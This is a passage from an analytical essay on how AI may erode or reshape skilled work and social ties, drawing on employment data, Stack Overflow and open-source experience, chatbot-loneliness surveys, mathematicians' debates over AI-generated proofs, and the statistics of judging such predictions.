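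AI may have had nothing to do with it. Higher interest rates or a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 could have hit the same occupations, though the American gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the comparison between workplaces is less clear than it looks, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them. An employer who expects AI to do junior work soon may also stop hiring juniors before adopting anything, in which case both kinds of workplace would cut back together.

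American data show the opposite on this point. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also find a decline in junior employment at firms that had adopted AI, compared with firms that hadn't. They identified adopters from job advertisements that mention AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements show who uses the tools. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents that write whole programs came into wide use, so the two countries' data overlap only for the period when the gap was smaller. Extending the Danish figures to 2026 would be more useful than another American study.

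Employment among young people is the most direct evidence for claim 1 so far. It could also matter for claim 2, because a profession that doesn't hire beginners will eventually run out of experts. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California at Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI speeds up senior engineers while younger ones lose the benefit of working with them. This is an informed opinion that payroll records can't confirm, because they don't show who learns from whom. There is also evidence of adaptation. Danes who used chatbots were more likely to move into a new occupation, often office or IT support work that doesn't require a formal qualification. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers, but too few moved to raise the average.

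### Forums and free software

For more than a decade, programmers who got stuck could post a question on Stack Overflow, and strangers would answer it for free. The answers stayed online for everyone. The site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, but fewer than 4,000 in December 2025.

AI can't explain all of the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. The number had been falling for years before ChatGPT, partly because volunteer moderators were quick to close questions as duplicates or badly phrased. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated the early effect of ChatGPT in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it wasn't yet much help.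 Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. Experienced users and beginners both posted less. The remaining posts got about as many votes as before, so AI wasn't just replacing the low-quality ones.

That fits the models of knowledge collapse, although programmers may be learning the same things in private chats. Even so, the site has largely lost its function, because a chatbot's explanation isn't available to the next person who gets stuck. The company has survived, partly by licensing the old answers to AI developers, so you couldn't tell from its accounts what its users have lost. This is the clearest case for claim 2 in the evidence from AI.

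Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no drop in discussions among programmers on Reddit comparable to the one on Stack Overflow, and suggest that the social side of the Reddit groups protected them. Stack Overflow had discouraged small talk to keep its answers tidy. People who came only for answers left when they found a quicker source, but company gave others a reason to stay.

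Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and improve. Volunteers called maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. A proposed change used to show that somebody had spent an evening or two understanding the project, and maintainers found their successors among the people who kept sending good ones. AI has made proposals easy to produce, so they no longer show that anyone made an effort.

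Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a tool for moving data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI output and only about one in twenty described a real flaw. Each report took time from three or four of the security team's seven members. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. The makers of the drawing tool tldraw began closing all proposals from outsiders that month. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, instead built a system in which a trusted person must vouch for newcomers before they can submit code. This restores some of the old trust, but talented newcomers who know nobody have to find a sponsor first.

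Most of these complaints are about poor AI output, while the erosion hypothesis is about good output. The volunteers' burden should ease as the models improve, and Stenberg has praised a researcher whose AI tools found dozens of real defects in curl. Tailwind, a free toolkit for styling web pages, fits the hypothesis better. AI models write Tailwind code well, and more people use it than ever. But they visit its instruction pages less, and the firm behind it relied on those pages to advertise its paid products. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, announced that traffic to the pages had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, and that the firm had laid off three of its four engineers. Within days, several large companies that use Tailwind offered to sponsor it.

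Tailwind is evidence for claim 1 and came close to being an example of claim 2. The toolkit survived because the loss was sudden and public, and because its richest users saw that they needed someone to maintain it. A small project whose two volunteers gradually leave gets no such attention.

### Friends and chatbots

To assess claim 3, one would have to look at the hotel owner's other ties, not just the one to the website firm. The largest recent survey of such ties, published by the polling company Gallup in November 2026, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, which is hard to reconcile with the idea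 that chatbots are leaving young people without friends.

Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI makes people lonely, or whether something else accounts for both, because they surveyed everyone only once. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 teenagers are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others talk to a chatbot as a friend. Then 10 of the 30 chatbot users are lonely (33%), against 10 of the other 70 (14%). A single survey could produce these figures whether chatbots had made some of the teenagers lonely or had no effect on anyone's mood.

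To separate the two, researchers could follow the same teenagers for some years or assign chatbots at random. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI did part of this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned each person to talk or type and to a type of subject. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and saw less of others. But participants decided how much to use it, and there was no group without a chatbot, so the direction of the effect is still unclear.

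Even if the link were proven, it would bear on only one part of claim 3, and only for young people, because the loneliness figures don't cover trust in strangers or participation. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice today might have asked an aunt or a teacher ten years ago, or nobody.

Gallup's most interesting result for skilled work, though it has little to do with AI, is that young people with no friends, in person or online, were more likely than others to lack a trusted adult outside the family. This held after allowing for country, age, sex, how urban the area was and how well they got on with their parents. Such an adult might be a teacher, a coach or, for a 20-year-old in a first job, a senior colleague. Gallup's data don't show how many young people find that adult at work.

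## What has happened in mathematics since proofs became plentiful?

Doctoral students in mathematics usually have a senior colleague who will talk with them for years. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes one such pair. Jacob Tsimerman arrived at Princeton in 2006, aged 18, and sought out the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who gave him a long list of books and papers. After eight months of reading, Tsimerman felt overwhelmed and pleaded for a problem instead. Sarnak chose one from the branch of the subject that Tsimerman liked least. Tsimerman solved it, and they wrote up the proof together. Sarnak then gave him problems that were far too hard. When Tsimerman came back months later with nothing, Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another, because he wanted his student to learn where the difficulties lie. One of those problems,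 the André–Oort conjecture, took Tsimerman and his collaborators until 2021 to solve. In July 2026 he won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under 40.

Unsolved problems served several purposes in this arrangement. Students trained on them, and whoever solved one first got the credit, a rule mathematicians call priority. Volunteers then refereed the proof for a journal, and universities hired people largely on their published papers. Few people on a hiring committee can follow a candidate's work in detail, but they could treat a proof as evidence of skill because finding one took years of training. A useful change to a free software project used to be similar evidence of the contributor's skill.

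### From ten problems to 722 manuscripts

The best controlled test of whether proofs are still scarce is First Proof. Working mathematicians send in research problems that they have solved but never posted online, so no model can have had access to the answers. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao describes the second batch. The organisers gave ten problems to four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026, and experts graded the solutions for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor changes. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars a problem.

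Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded a test of their own products, and that their money went into research grants for the referees. A grant could make a referee more lenient about style, but there was less room for leniency about correctness because the contributors already knew how to solve their problems. The score of seven also takes the best of four systems on each problem, so someone using only one might have done worse.

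Weinreich's essay opens with a more ordinary case. Ronnie Cheng had finished a dense, specialised paper of the kind that makes up most of mathematics. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the problem to Danus, an AI system with no access to the paper. In July, Cheng and two colleagues reported that Danus had written an equivalent proof. Most mathematicians never work on a famous problem, so this result threatens more of them than the solution to a famous one would.

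The best-known AI solution came on 8 September, when OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This million-dollar prize problem asks whether the equations for flowing water and air always have well-behaved solutions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, relays reports that the work took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. If so, solutions like this are too expensive to be abundant.

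A dispute over credit followed within a day. On 9 September the programmer Simon Willison reposted a complaint by Tao that the mere rumour of somebody working on a problem could now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project had reached its potential (Willison, 2026). Two days later, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, wrote that AI companies, none of which they named, often announced solutions in a rush, with no time to cite the earlier work of others, and that this raised questions of plagiarism.

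These are two separate complaints. A company can fix a missing citation by adding it. Overtaking a rival is fair under the rule of priority, and mathematicians have done it to each other for centuries, but a company can now put more resources into it. A human competitor who hears a rumour still has to spend months learning the approach, which usually gives the first group time to finish.

The October release came much closer to abundance. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and within a day it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced manuscripts on roughly one in eleven.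 Most of the results took only one agent, compared with as many as 10,000 for Navier–Stokes, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). If two referees had each spent 20 hours on every manuscript, the reviews would have taken nearly 29,000 hours, or about sixteen years of full-time work.

### Where the proofs pile up

Tao had described this problem before it arrived, in an essay that grew out of a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Most people were then arguing about how good the machines are. Tao sets that question aside and asks readers to accept, whether or not they believe or like it, what he calls a Working Hypothesis that AI will reasonably soon do a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematics at a reasonable cost. He then asks what mathematicians want from their subject in that case.

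Mathematicians have wanted, among other things, solved problems, new theories, a community, and students who can carry on the work. These used to arrive together. A hard problem led somebody to a new technique, researchers gathered around it and trained students in it, and eventually somebody wrote the textbook. Counting solved problems was therefore a decent way to track the rest. Terence Tao thinks AI will break this link through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

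He then lists what has to happen before a solution does the field any good.

1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. Somebody checks that it is correct.
3. Somebody writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. Other mathematicians, starting with editors and referees, accept it and begin to use it.
5. It enters the textbooks, in its most natural form and with the best proof rather than the first.

AI speeds up the first step most. It also helps a good deal with checking, because software such as Lean can verify a proof written as computer code, but checking has still fallen behind. A website that collects the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao writes that no expert has offered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and that some of the people who submitted them admit they aren't qualified to judge.

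Writing up is harder to assess. Tao says current models spend too long on trivial steps and too little on the new idea. He expects them to improve, but worries that their proofs could then become too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, it tends to show, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such pages.

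Authors can't do the fourth step themselves, and the volunteers who do it get little credit. The fifth is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable, partly because AI models learned mathematics from theories that people had already tidied up this way. Mathematicians designed most of their institutions, including journals, prizes and hiring, on the assumption that proofs would be scarce, and he expects those institutions to work badly now that the later steps are scarce instead. He grants that the strain on referees began before AI.

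The diagnosis fits the autumn's events well, but the claim that people will remain essential to the later steps is weaker. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a century-old claim about when certain equations can be reversed, which disproved it in three or more dimensions. Anyone with some training can check the counterexample by hand, but it's hard to see where it came from. Tao published an explanation on his blog, and Weinreich points out that, by Tao's own account, it reported ideas he got from an AI. Weinreich compares this to an old trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which guarantees a respectable score without the novice contributing anything.

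Comparing Tao to a novice is a little unfair, since Tao knew which explanations were good and the novice doesn't know which moves are. But the comparison suggests that the later steps may soon be limited by people's willingness to do them rather than by their skill. Tao wants to move some of the prestige of finding proofs to the people who digest them. Weinreich replies that checking a flood of machine-written papers sounds boring, and that journals will probably hand refereeing to machines as well.

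### What mathematicians think they could lose

The first organised response came before the biggest results. On 2 June 2026, a working group from a September 2025 meeting of about 60 people in Leiden published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly about who controls the subject. The group fears that researchers will choose problems because a machine can handle them, and that companies will announce results by press release and leave out the human work behind them. It says these threats fall hardest on students and people early in their careers. It asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, take responsibility for every proof they publish and give credit only to people. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

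The medallists' declaration of 11 September, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, comes closest to the erosion hypothesis. The 25 original signatories write that solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding, and that they often choose a student's problem for the skills it will develop. They say an idea becomes part of mathematics when people discuss, simplify and teach it, and warn that if nobody is willing to do this for AI-produced ideas, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost". About 8,000 people had signed by late September.

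The warning is conditional. A problem still trains people after a machine has solved it, just as an exercise does when the answer is at the back of the book. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, gives an example without quite intending to in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, starting with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The differences between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He noticed that repeated differences become constant for any power, and that the constant is always a factorial (here 3 × 2 × 1). He never got near proving the theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it better than he otherwise would have.

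Gowers learned plenty from the case of cubes, which Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier, but he didn't know it was solved. A student today can have the answer in a minute, and will probably suspect this before starting. An old problem also doesn't offer the reward of a new result, which steadied Tsimerman, who said his first paper had seemed impossible until he had written it. So the chain of training could break if too few students will spend three years on something that earns them no new result, even though every problem still works as training. Tao's remedy is to restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians.

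Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He didn't sign mainly because the letter seems to imply that only some mathematicians have the right attitude. He says some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. The second group has more to lose, and the letter treats the problem solving they love as only a means to understanding. Tsimerman, who didn't sign either, wrote in May that many people enjoy mathematics chiefly as problem solving and might not want to continue if that disappeared. Gowers has already felt something like this. He leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the group lost one of its main motivations when language models succeeded without that insight.

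Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, does not see this change as a loss. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen writes that technology has made many once-valuable skills obsolete. Finding longitude at sea used to take enormous effort and attract official rewards, and GPS now does it for people with no expertise. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, Nguyen counts that as a discovery. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and the proof classifying the finite simple groups (the building blocks of symmetry) runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

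The longitude example is meant to show that a skilled group can disappear without loss. That's reasonable for navigation, because sailors only wanted to know where they were. The example of the finite simple groups works less well. The experts worried that the few people who understood that proof would die before anyone else understood it, and some of them have spent decades rewriting it in volumes that have been appearing since 1994. They treated a correct proof that nobody fully understood as unfinished.

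The second response in the same post is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agrees that mathematics is about understanding and asks why mathematicians never rewarded it. Departments count papers and citations, and committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This seems to be the strongest criticism of the medallists, who describe what AI companies are doing wrong but say little about what universities should change. It is also rather hopeful, because if mathematicians created these incentives, they can change them, whereas they can't do much about OpenAI.

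At one end of the range of views, Weinreich calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics, with some university posts reserved for people who avoid it. At the other, *Math after AI*, an essay on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, doubts that an AI-free mathematics could survive as an academic field, and asks whether an AI-free paper could even cite a theorem that a machine had proved. The essayist takes comfort from the fact that Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous largely for organising known results, and that scientists lived on patronage, legal work or private wealth long before anybody paid them for research. If rewarding people chiefly for new theorems is a fairly recent custom, mathematicians may be able to replace it without losing their much older community.

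### What they have done so far

Opinions are easier to find than evidence of changed behaviour. The clearest change is in the rules on disclosure. When the Leiden working group published its declaration in June, many journals, publishers and professional organisations already had guidelines on how authors should report their use of AI, although nobody can tell how many authors use it without saying so. The uses disclosed can also be minor. Tao's essay, for example, lists literature searches, diagrams, autocompleted text and the conversion of his slides. Some people have suggested naming an abstract author such as Claude, according to Weinreich, who disagrees.

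Secrecy would do more damage. Tao fears that people will stop sharing promising research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science, and he has compared the use of good open problems to mining a non-renewable resource. He is describing an incentive, and nobody has counted the problems that people now keep to themselves. Secrecy has a precedent in sixteenth-century Italy, where mathematicians won jobs by beating each other in equation-solving contests and kept methods such as the solution of the cubic equation secret. Mathematicians today may find it safer to hide their questions. In response to this danger, Klainerman has proposed an academic consortium that would give researchers powerful AI tools with enforceable guarantees for their unpublished ideas.

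If secrecy spread, students would probably suffer first, because they depend on others to tell them which problems are worth trying. Forecasts about AI also harm students. Tsimerman told Quanta that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because he doesn't want to prepare them for a career that may not exist. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible and says that many younger researchers now wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense. Even if a forecast is wrong, it can lead a professor who believes it to stop training students.

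It's too early to tell from doctoral applications whether students are giving up on mathematics. Most American programmes collect applications in December and January for the following autumn, so the students who started in 2026 had applied before May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry and many mathematicians first took notice. The first students to apply since the Navier–Stokes problem was solved are doing so this winter.

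Some established mathematicians have left for AI. illuminem's *The math legend who just left academia* summarises a newspaper report on Ken Ono, a number theorist who gave up a post at the University of Virginia to join a start-up run by a 24-year-old. Jacob Tsimerman's case has caused confusion because he made two moves in quick succession. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reported on 31 July that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI to work on AI safety. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reported that he took a leave of absence from the university rather than resigning. News came on 8 September that he would be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco area for a semester.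 Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute is independent of OpenAI and all other companies, and that its first full research semester begins in January 2027.

A few prominent departures can't show how many people are leaving, but money isn't the only draw, since Tsimerman says he thinks AI safety is the most important question of our time. The working group in Leiden also attributed departures to companies offering lucrative jobs while universities are short of funds and academic posts are insecure.

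The pressure is most visible at journals. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) reports that automated submissions have overwhelmed several journals to the point that they have stopped considering new manuscripts, including *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*. In terms of the four claims, this is the closest mathematics has come to an institution losing its function. It may be temporary, since editors can start considering manuscripts again once they have a better filter.

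The proposals for what journals should do next all aim to certify that people understand a result. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Lehalle wants authors to state why they chose the problem and which steps of the argument are weak or reusable. A reader of Pythagoras's theorem learns different things from a proof that cuts up areas and one that compares similar triangles, and a verdict of "correct" does not capture that difference. Weinreich would let anybody who demonstrates full command of a paper claim co-ownership of it, even years after publication. Weinreich admits this would take an immense amount of time, because explaining one paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course, but it would bring people together in a room, which refereeing never did.

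Mathematicians have also formed new groups, as the adaptation hypothesis would predict. Weinreich's essay drew about 150 emails and led to the Association for Human Mathematics. More than 100 people launched the association on 9 September, and it had about 700 members a few weeks later. On 21 September nine leading mathematicians set up an advisory group to guide AI companies. Members of a threatened trade often draw together at first, as the Luddites did, so a few months of organising is weak evidence for that hypothesis. Gowers worries that the community could split bitterly instead.

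### Why the rest of society may not follow

Mathematics is a tiny field whose members share journals, conferences and an international union, so 25 people could agree on a text within a week and gather thousands of signatures the next. Programmers and accountants number in the millions and have nothing like this. If mathematicians adapt quickly, it may be largely because they know each other well, so their example may be weak evidence of how societies cope.

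Proofs are also unusually easy to check. The Leiden working group explains that software can verify a formal proof without human oversight, which gives companies an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training their models. This is one reason AI reached mathematics so early. Legal arguments and diagnoses have no such test, so AI-generated solutions may become abundant more slowly in law and medicine, and lawyers and doctors may remain the checkers for longer. Abundance would also hurt them more, because large numbers of answers do more harm when they are hard to check.

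The third difference is that governments and universities pay for most research mathematics, and hardly anyone buys theorems. Windows on Theory notes that a university pays mathematicians' salaries but largely leaves it to other mathematicians to judge their work, and that tenure protects people from their employers. So a professor can keep their job after an AI model masters their speciality. This makes mathematicians the nearest thing yet to the website programmers on a salary for life, because they have kept their pay while demand for what they do best may be disappearing. They are still useful as teachers, but many are plainly distressed, which is some evidence that replacing people's income wouldn't replace everything they value in their work.

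For the same reason, mathematics offers little evidence about trust in society at large. The ties at risk are between colleagues, or between teachers and students. Few members of the public ever relied on a number theorist the way the hotel owner relied on the website firm.

Public money also doesn't protect everyone equally. The medallists have permanent posts, or could easily get them, so they can wait ten years for the referees to catch up. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract can't wait that long when the journal they planned to submit to has stopped taking submissions.

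## Why is it hard to judge such predictions in advance?

A mathematician whose contract ends next summer has to guess now what the profession will look like in 2036. Governments that pay for universities and apprenticeships have to make the same guess about dozens of trades. It is hard to base these guesses on the effects of earlier inventions because people disagree about which ones are enough like AI to compare.

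### Twenty-four technologies

One reply to claim 4, the lasting breakdown of social order, is that people feared many earlier inventions and society is still here. We can work out how reassuring this should be. *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar about 10,000 years of technological change, lists 24 *general-purpose technologies*, which are used across most of the economy and change the way many other things are done. The list starts with the domestication of plants and animals, includes writing, iron, printing and steam, and ends with the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

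Suppose that none of the 24 ended social order, and that each carried the same unknown risk p of doing so. The chance of getting through all of them is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 24 times. If p were 12%, that chance would be about 5%, so with any larger risk our survival would look like a fluke. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

Laplace's rule, a rough method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a risk of 1 in 26, or about 4%, for the next technology after 24 safe transitions in 10,000 years. The true risk could be far lower, since the record also fits a risk of zero, but 24 cases can't rule out a risk of one in ten.

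The bound also depends on how many cases one counts. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asks why ships are on the list when the screw, the pulley and the lever are not. Lipsey and his co-authors include ships because ships can carry almost anything, but a screw can go into almost any machine. They reply that definitions matter less than the use people make of them, and in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey accept that marginal cases may stay uncertain. That uncertainty is reasonable in a history of economic growth, but here it can change the answer from a 3% limit to no limit.

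| Technologies that count as precedents | Number | Upper bound on the risk from the next one |
|---|---|---|
| The list plus pulleys, screws and similar devices | about 100 | 3% |
| The full list | 24 | 12% |
| Those since the start of the Industrial Revolution | 14 | 19% |
| Those that store, copy or process information: writing, printing, computers, the Internet | 4 | 53% |
| Those that do skilled mental work in most trades at once | 0 | None |

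Defenders of the erosion hypothesis would choose the last row, because they think AI, unlike earlier machines, leaves people few related trades to move into. That row has no precedents, so history would then support neither a high estimate of the risk nor a low one.

The list of 24 technologies is also a poor record of upheaval, because Bekar and his co-authors define them by their technical characteristics and not by their effects on the economy. It includes the factory system but omits the power loom and the dial telephone that replaced the operators, though such machines caused some of the worst disruption in the history of skilled work. Mokyr notes that, by the book's own account, steam was a fairly minor factor in the Industrial Revolution.

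Even the claim that none of the 24 ended social order depends on which society one considers. The three-masted ship brought Spaniards to Hispaniola in 1492, and within about fifty years disease and forced labour had destroyed Taíno society there. The Taíno didn't adopt the ship, so a historian who studies only the societies that adopted it counts it as a success. Counting it as a failure raises the upper bound on the full list from 12% to 18%.

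Societies that broke up also left fewer records. After the palace kingdoms of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, Greeks went some four centuries without writing. Historians know how the palaces kept their accounts largely because the fires that destroyed them happened to bake the clay tablets, and where there was no fire, no records may have survived. Nobody knows whether a new technology played a part in the collapse.

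This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a risk only from those who survived it. Suppose each new technology had broken up half of the societies that adopted it, and the other half had found new roles for their people. A historician in a surviving society could still list 24 technologies and no disasters. The problem is smaller for the past 250 years, when records are good, but that period has only 14 cases, which give a bound of 19%.

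### Evidence that both hypotheses predict

The precedents settle little, and early data may not help much either, because the erosion and adaptation hypotheses can predict the same results. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the erosion hypothesis is right and a 90% chance that the adaptation hypothesis is, and then a national survey shows that trust has fallen. If erosion is right, a fall was very likely, say 90%. But defenders of adaptation also expect a dip while old ties break and new ones form, so they might put the chance of a fall at 80%. With those numbers, the survey should raise the reader's probability for erosion only from 10% to about 11%.

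In 1,000 countries that match the reader's beliefs, 100 would be eroding and 900 adapting. Trust would fall in 90 of the first group and 720 of the second. Only 90 of those 810 countries, or 11%, would be eroding, so seeing trust fall barely changes the reader's initial estimate of 10%.

Some evidence could help distinguish erosion from adaptation, but it would take years to collect. For example, ten years after a trade collapsed, it might turn out that nobody had taken over the training and companionship it used to provide, even in towns with money to spare. Suppose this result has a 60% chance under erosion and a 10% chance under adaptation. If a reader initially gives erosion a 10% chance, then 100 of 1,000 imagined countries would be eroding and 900 adapting. The result would appear in 60 of the eroding countries and 90 of the adapting ones, so seeing it would raise the reader's belief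 in erosion from 10% to 40%. A result that was about equally likely under both hypotheses would barely change that belief.

Weak evidence can add up if the pieces are independent. If each of ten independent declines had a 90% chance of happening under one hypothesis and an 80% chance under the other, seeing all ten would raise a reader's belief in the first from 10% to about 27%. But the signs that worry people are rarely independent. Fewer junior jobs, a quieter programming forum and lower union membership in the same three years may all come from one economic slowdown, in which case they count as little more than one observation.

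The percentages in these calculations are invented, and people can reasonably choose others. Someone who thinks a healthy society should barely dip might put the chance of a fall under adaptation at 30%. The same survey would then raise their belief from 10% to 25%. Two readers can therefore start with the same belief, see the same survey and do the arithmetic correctly, yet disagree about how worried to be. The starting belief matters even more, since a reader who began at 50% would end at 53% with the original percentages.

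Good news is also hard to interpret. If trust held steady, the first reader's belief in erosion would drop from 10% to about 5%, assuming erosion shows up early, but it may show up late. In the toy example of a community losing its knowledge, each loss was smaller than the one before until people gave up learning altogether.

### Counting friends

These calculations depend on a survey being able to show whether cohesion has fallen. American researchers have been trying to determine this for about thirty years, and two of their best-known findings show how difficult it is.

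Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, an article in 1995 and a book in 2000, argued that Americans had withdrawn from community life since the 1960s. The title refers to his finding that the number of people who bowled rose by about 10% between 1980 and 1993, while the number who bowled in leagues fell by about 40%. Putnam also showed that membership of the national parent-teacher association had dropped by nearly half since its peak. Everett Ladd, a political scientist who ran a polling archive, objected that many parents had moved to local school groups that paid no dues to the national body. Putnam granted that this explained some of the fall but not all of it.

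In *Understanding the American Decline in Social Capital*, Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2003) re-examined surveys from 1952 onward and concluded that the decline was real but that earlier work had overstated it. After adjusting for education, they found that volunteering had fallen only slightly, group membership somewhat more, and entertaining at home the most. They linked the drop in entertaining to women taking paid jobs. Putnam had given more weight to television and to the passing of an unusually civic generation in explaining the overall decline. So decades after the decline began, researchers still disagreed about its size and causes, even though the United States has some of the best social surveys in the world.

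The second finding looked far more alarming. In 1985 and 2004, the General Social Survey, a long-running national study, asked Americans to name the people with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months. Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and Matthew Brashears reported in *Social Isolation in America* (2006) that the average number had fallen from about three to about two, and that the share who named nobody had risen from 10% to nearly 25%. Newspapers took this to mean that one American in four had no one to talk to.

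Other sociologists doubted this, because friendship doesn't usually change so fast and other surveys showed nothing like it. The survey's organisers then found that they had wrongly recorded 41 people as naming nobody, but correcting this lowered the share who named nobody by only about two percentage points. In 2013 Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin examined the answers interviewer by interviewer. Some interviewers had recorded improbably large numbers of people with no confidants. Interviewers had to ask several further questions about each name a person gave, so a tired interviewer could finish sooner by getting no names. Paik and Sanchagrin concluded that the networks had only seemed to shrink because of how the interviewers had worked.

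People who accepted the 2006 result would have been wrong for seven years, even if they had calculated correctly how much to change their beliefs. If the same thing happened with a survey of trust in 2028, the correction might not come until 2035.

Studies of AI add to this difficulty because many of them argue from theory instead of measuring effects. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies published between 2010 and the end of 2024, of which 768 dealt with well-being. Social cohesion had recently become the most common topic among those 768, but 64% of the studies on it were conceptual. About half of the cohesion studies expected AI to do harm. That figure describes academics' opinions, and Luna Carmeno and colleagues suggest that it partly reflects who writes on the subject,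 since sociologists tend to study broad effects over long periods while engineers study whether a particular tool works. The review's social cohesion category also includes surveillance, misinformation and the concentration of power, so much of the pessimism may have little to do with trust between neighbours.

Better data wouldn't end every dispute, because some people disagree about what counts as a social tie. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mostly about forecasts and causes when the subject was human extinction or jobs, but definitions and values mattered much more when it was human relationships. The paper compares Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doesn't dispute Kuyda's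 evidence that people feel less lonely, but he questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that anyone was trying to measure.

The guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and the software often had to fill in steps the speakers left out. But survey designers face the same question. If a teenager lists a chatbot as a confidant, they have to decide whether the teenager's network has gained a member or lost a person. Two surveys of the same town could show cohesion moving in opposite directions if only one counts chatbots.

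### The Internet paradox

Even a careful measurement of a real effect can mislead if the effect doesn't last. In 1995 and 1996 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh computers and Internet access, and followed them for one to two years. *Internet Paradox* (1998) reported that, among 169 people in 73 households, those who used the Internet more went on to talk less with their families, have fewer friends and acquaintances, and become somewhat lonelier and more depressed. Kraut and colleagues called this a paradox because people had used the Internet mostly to communicate.

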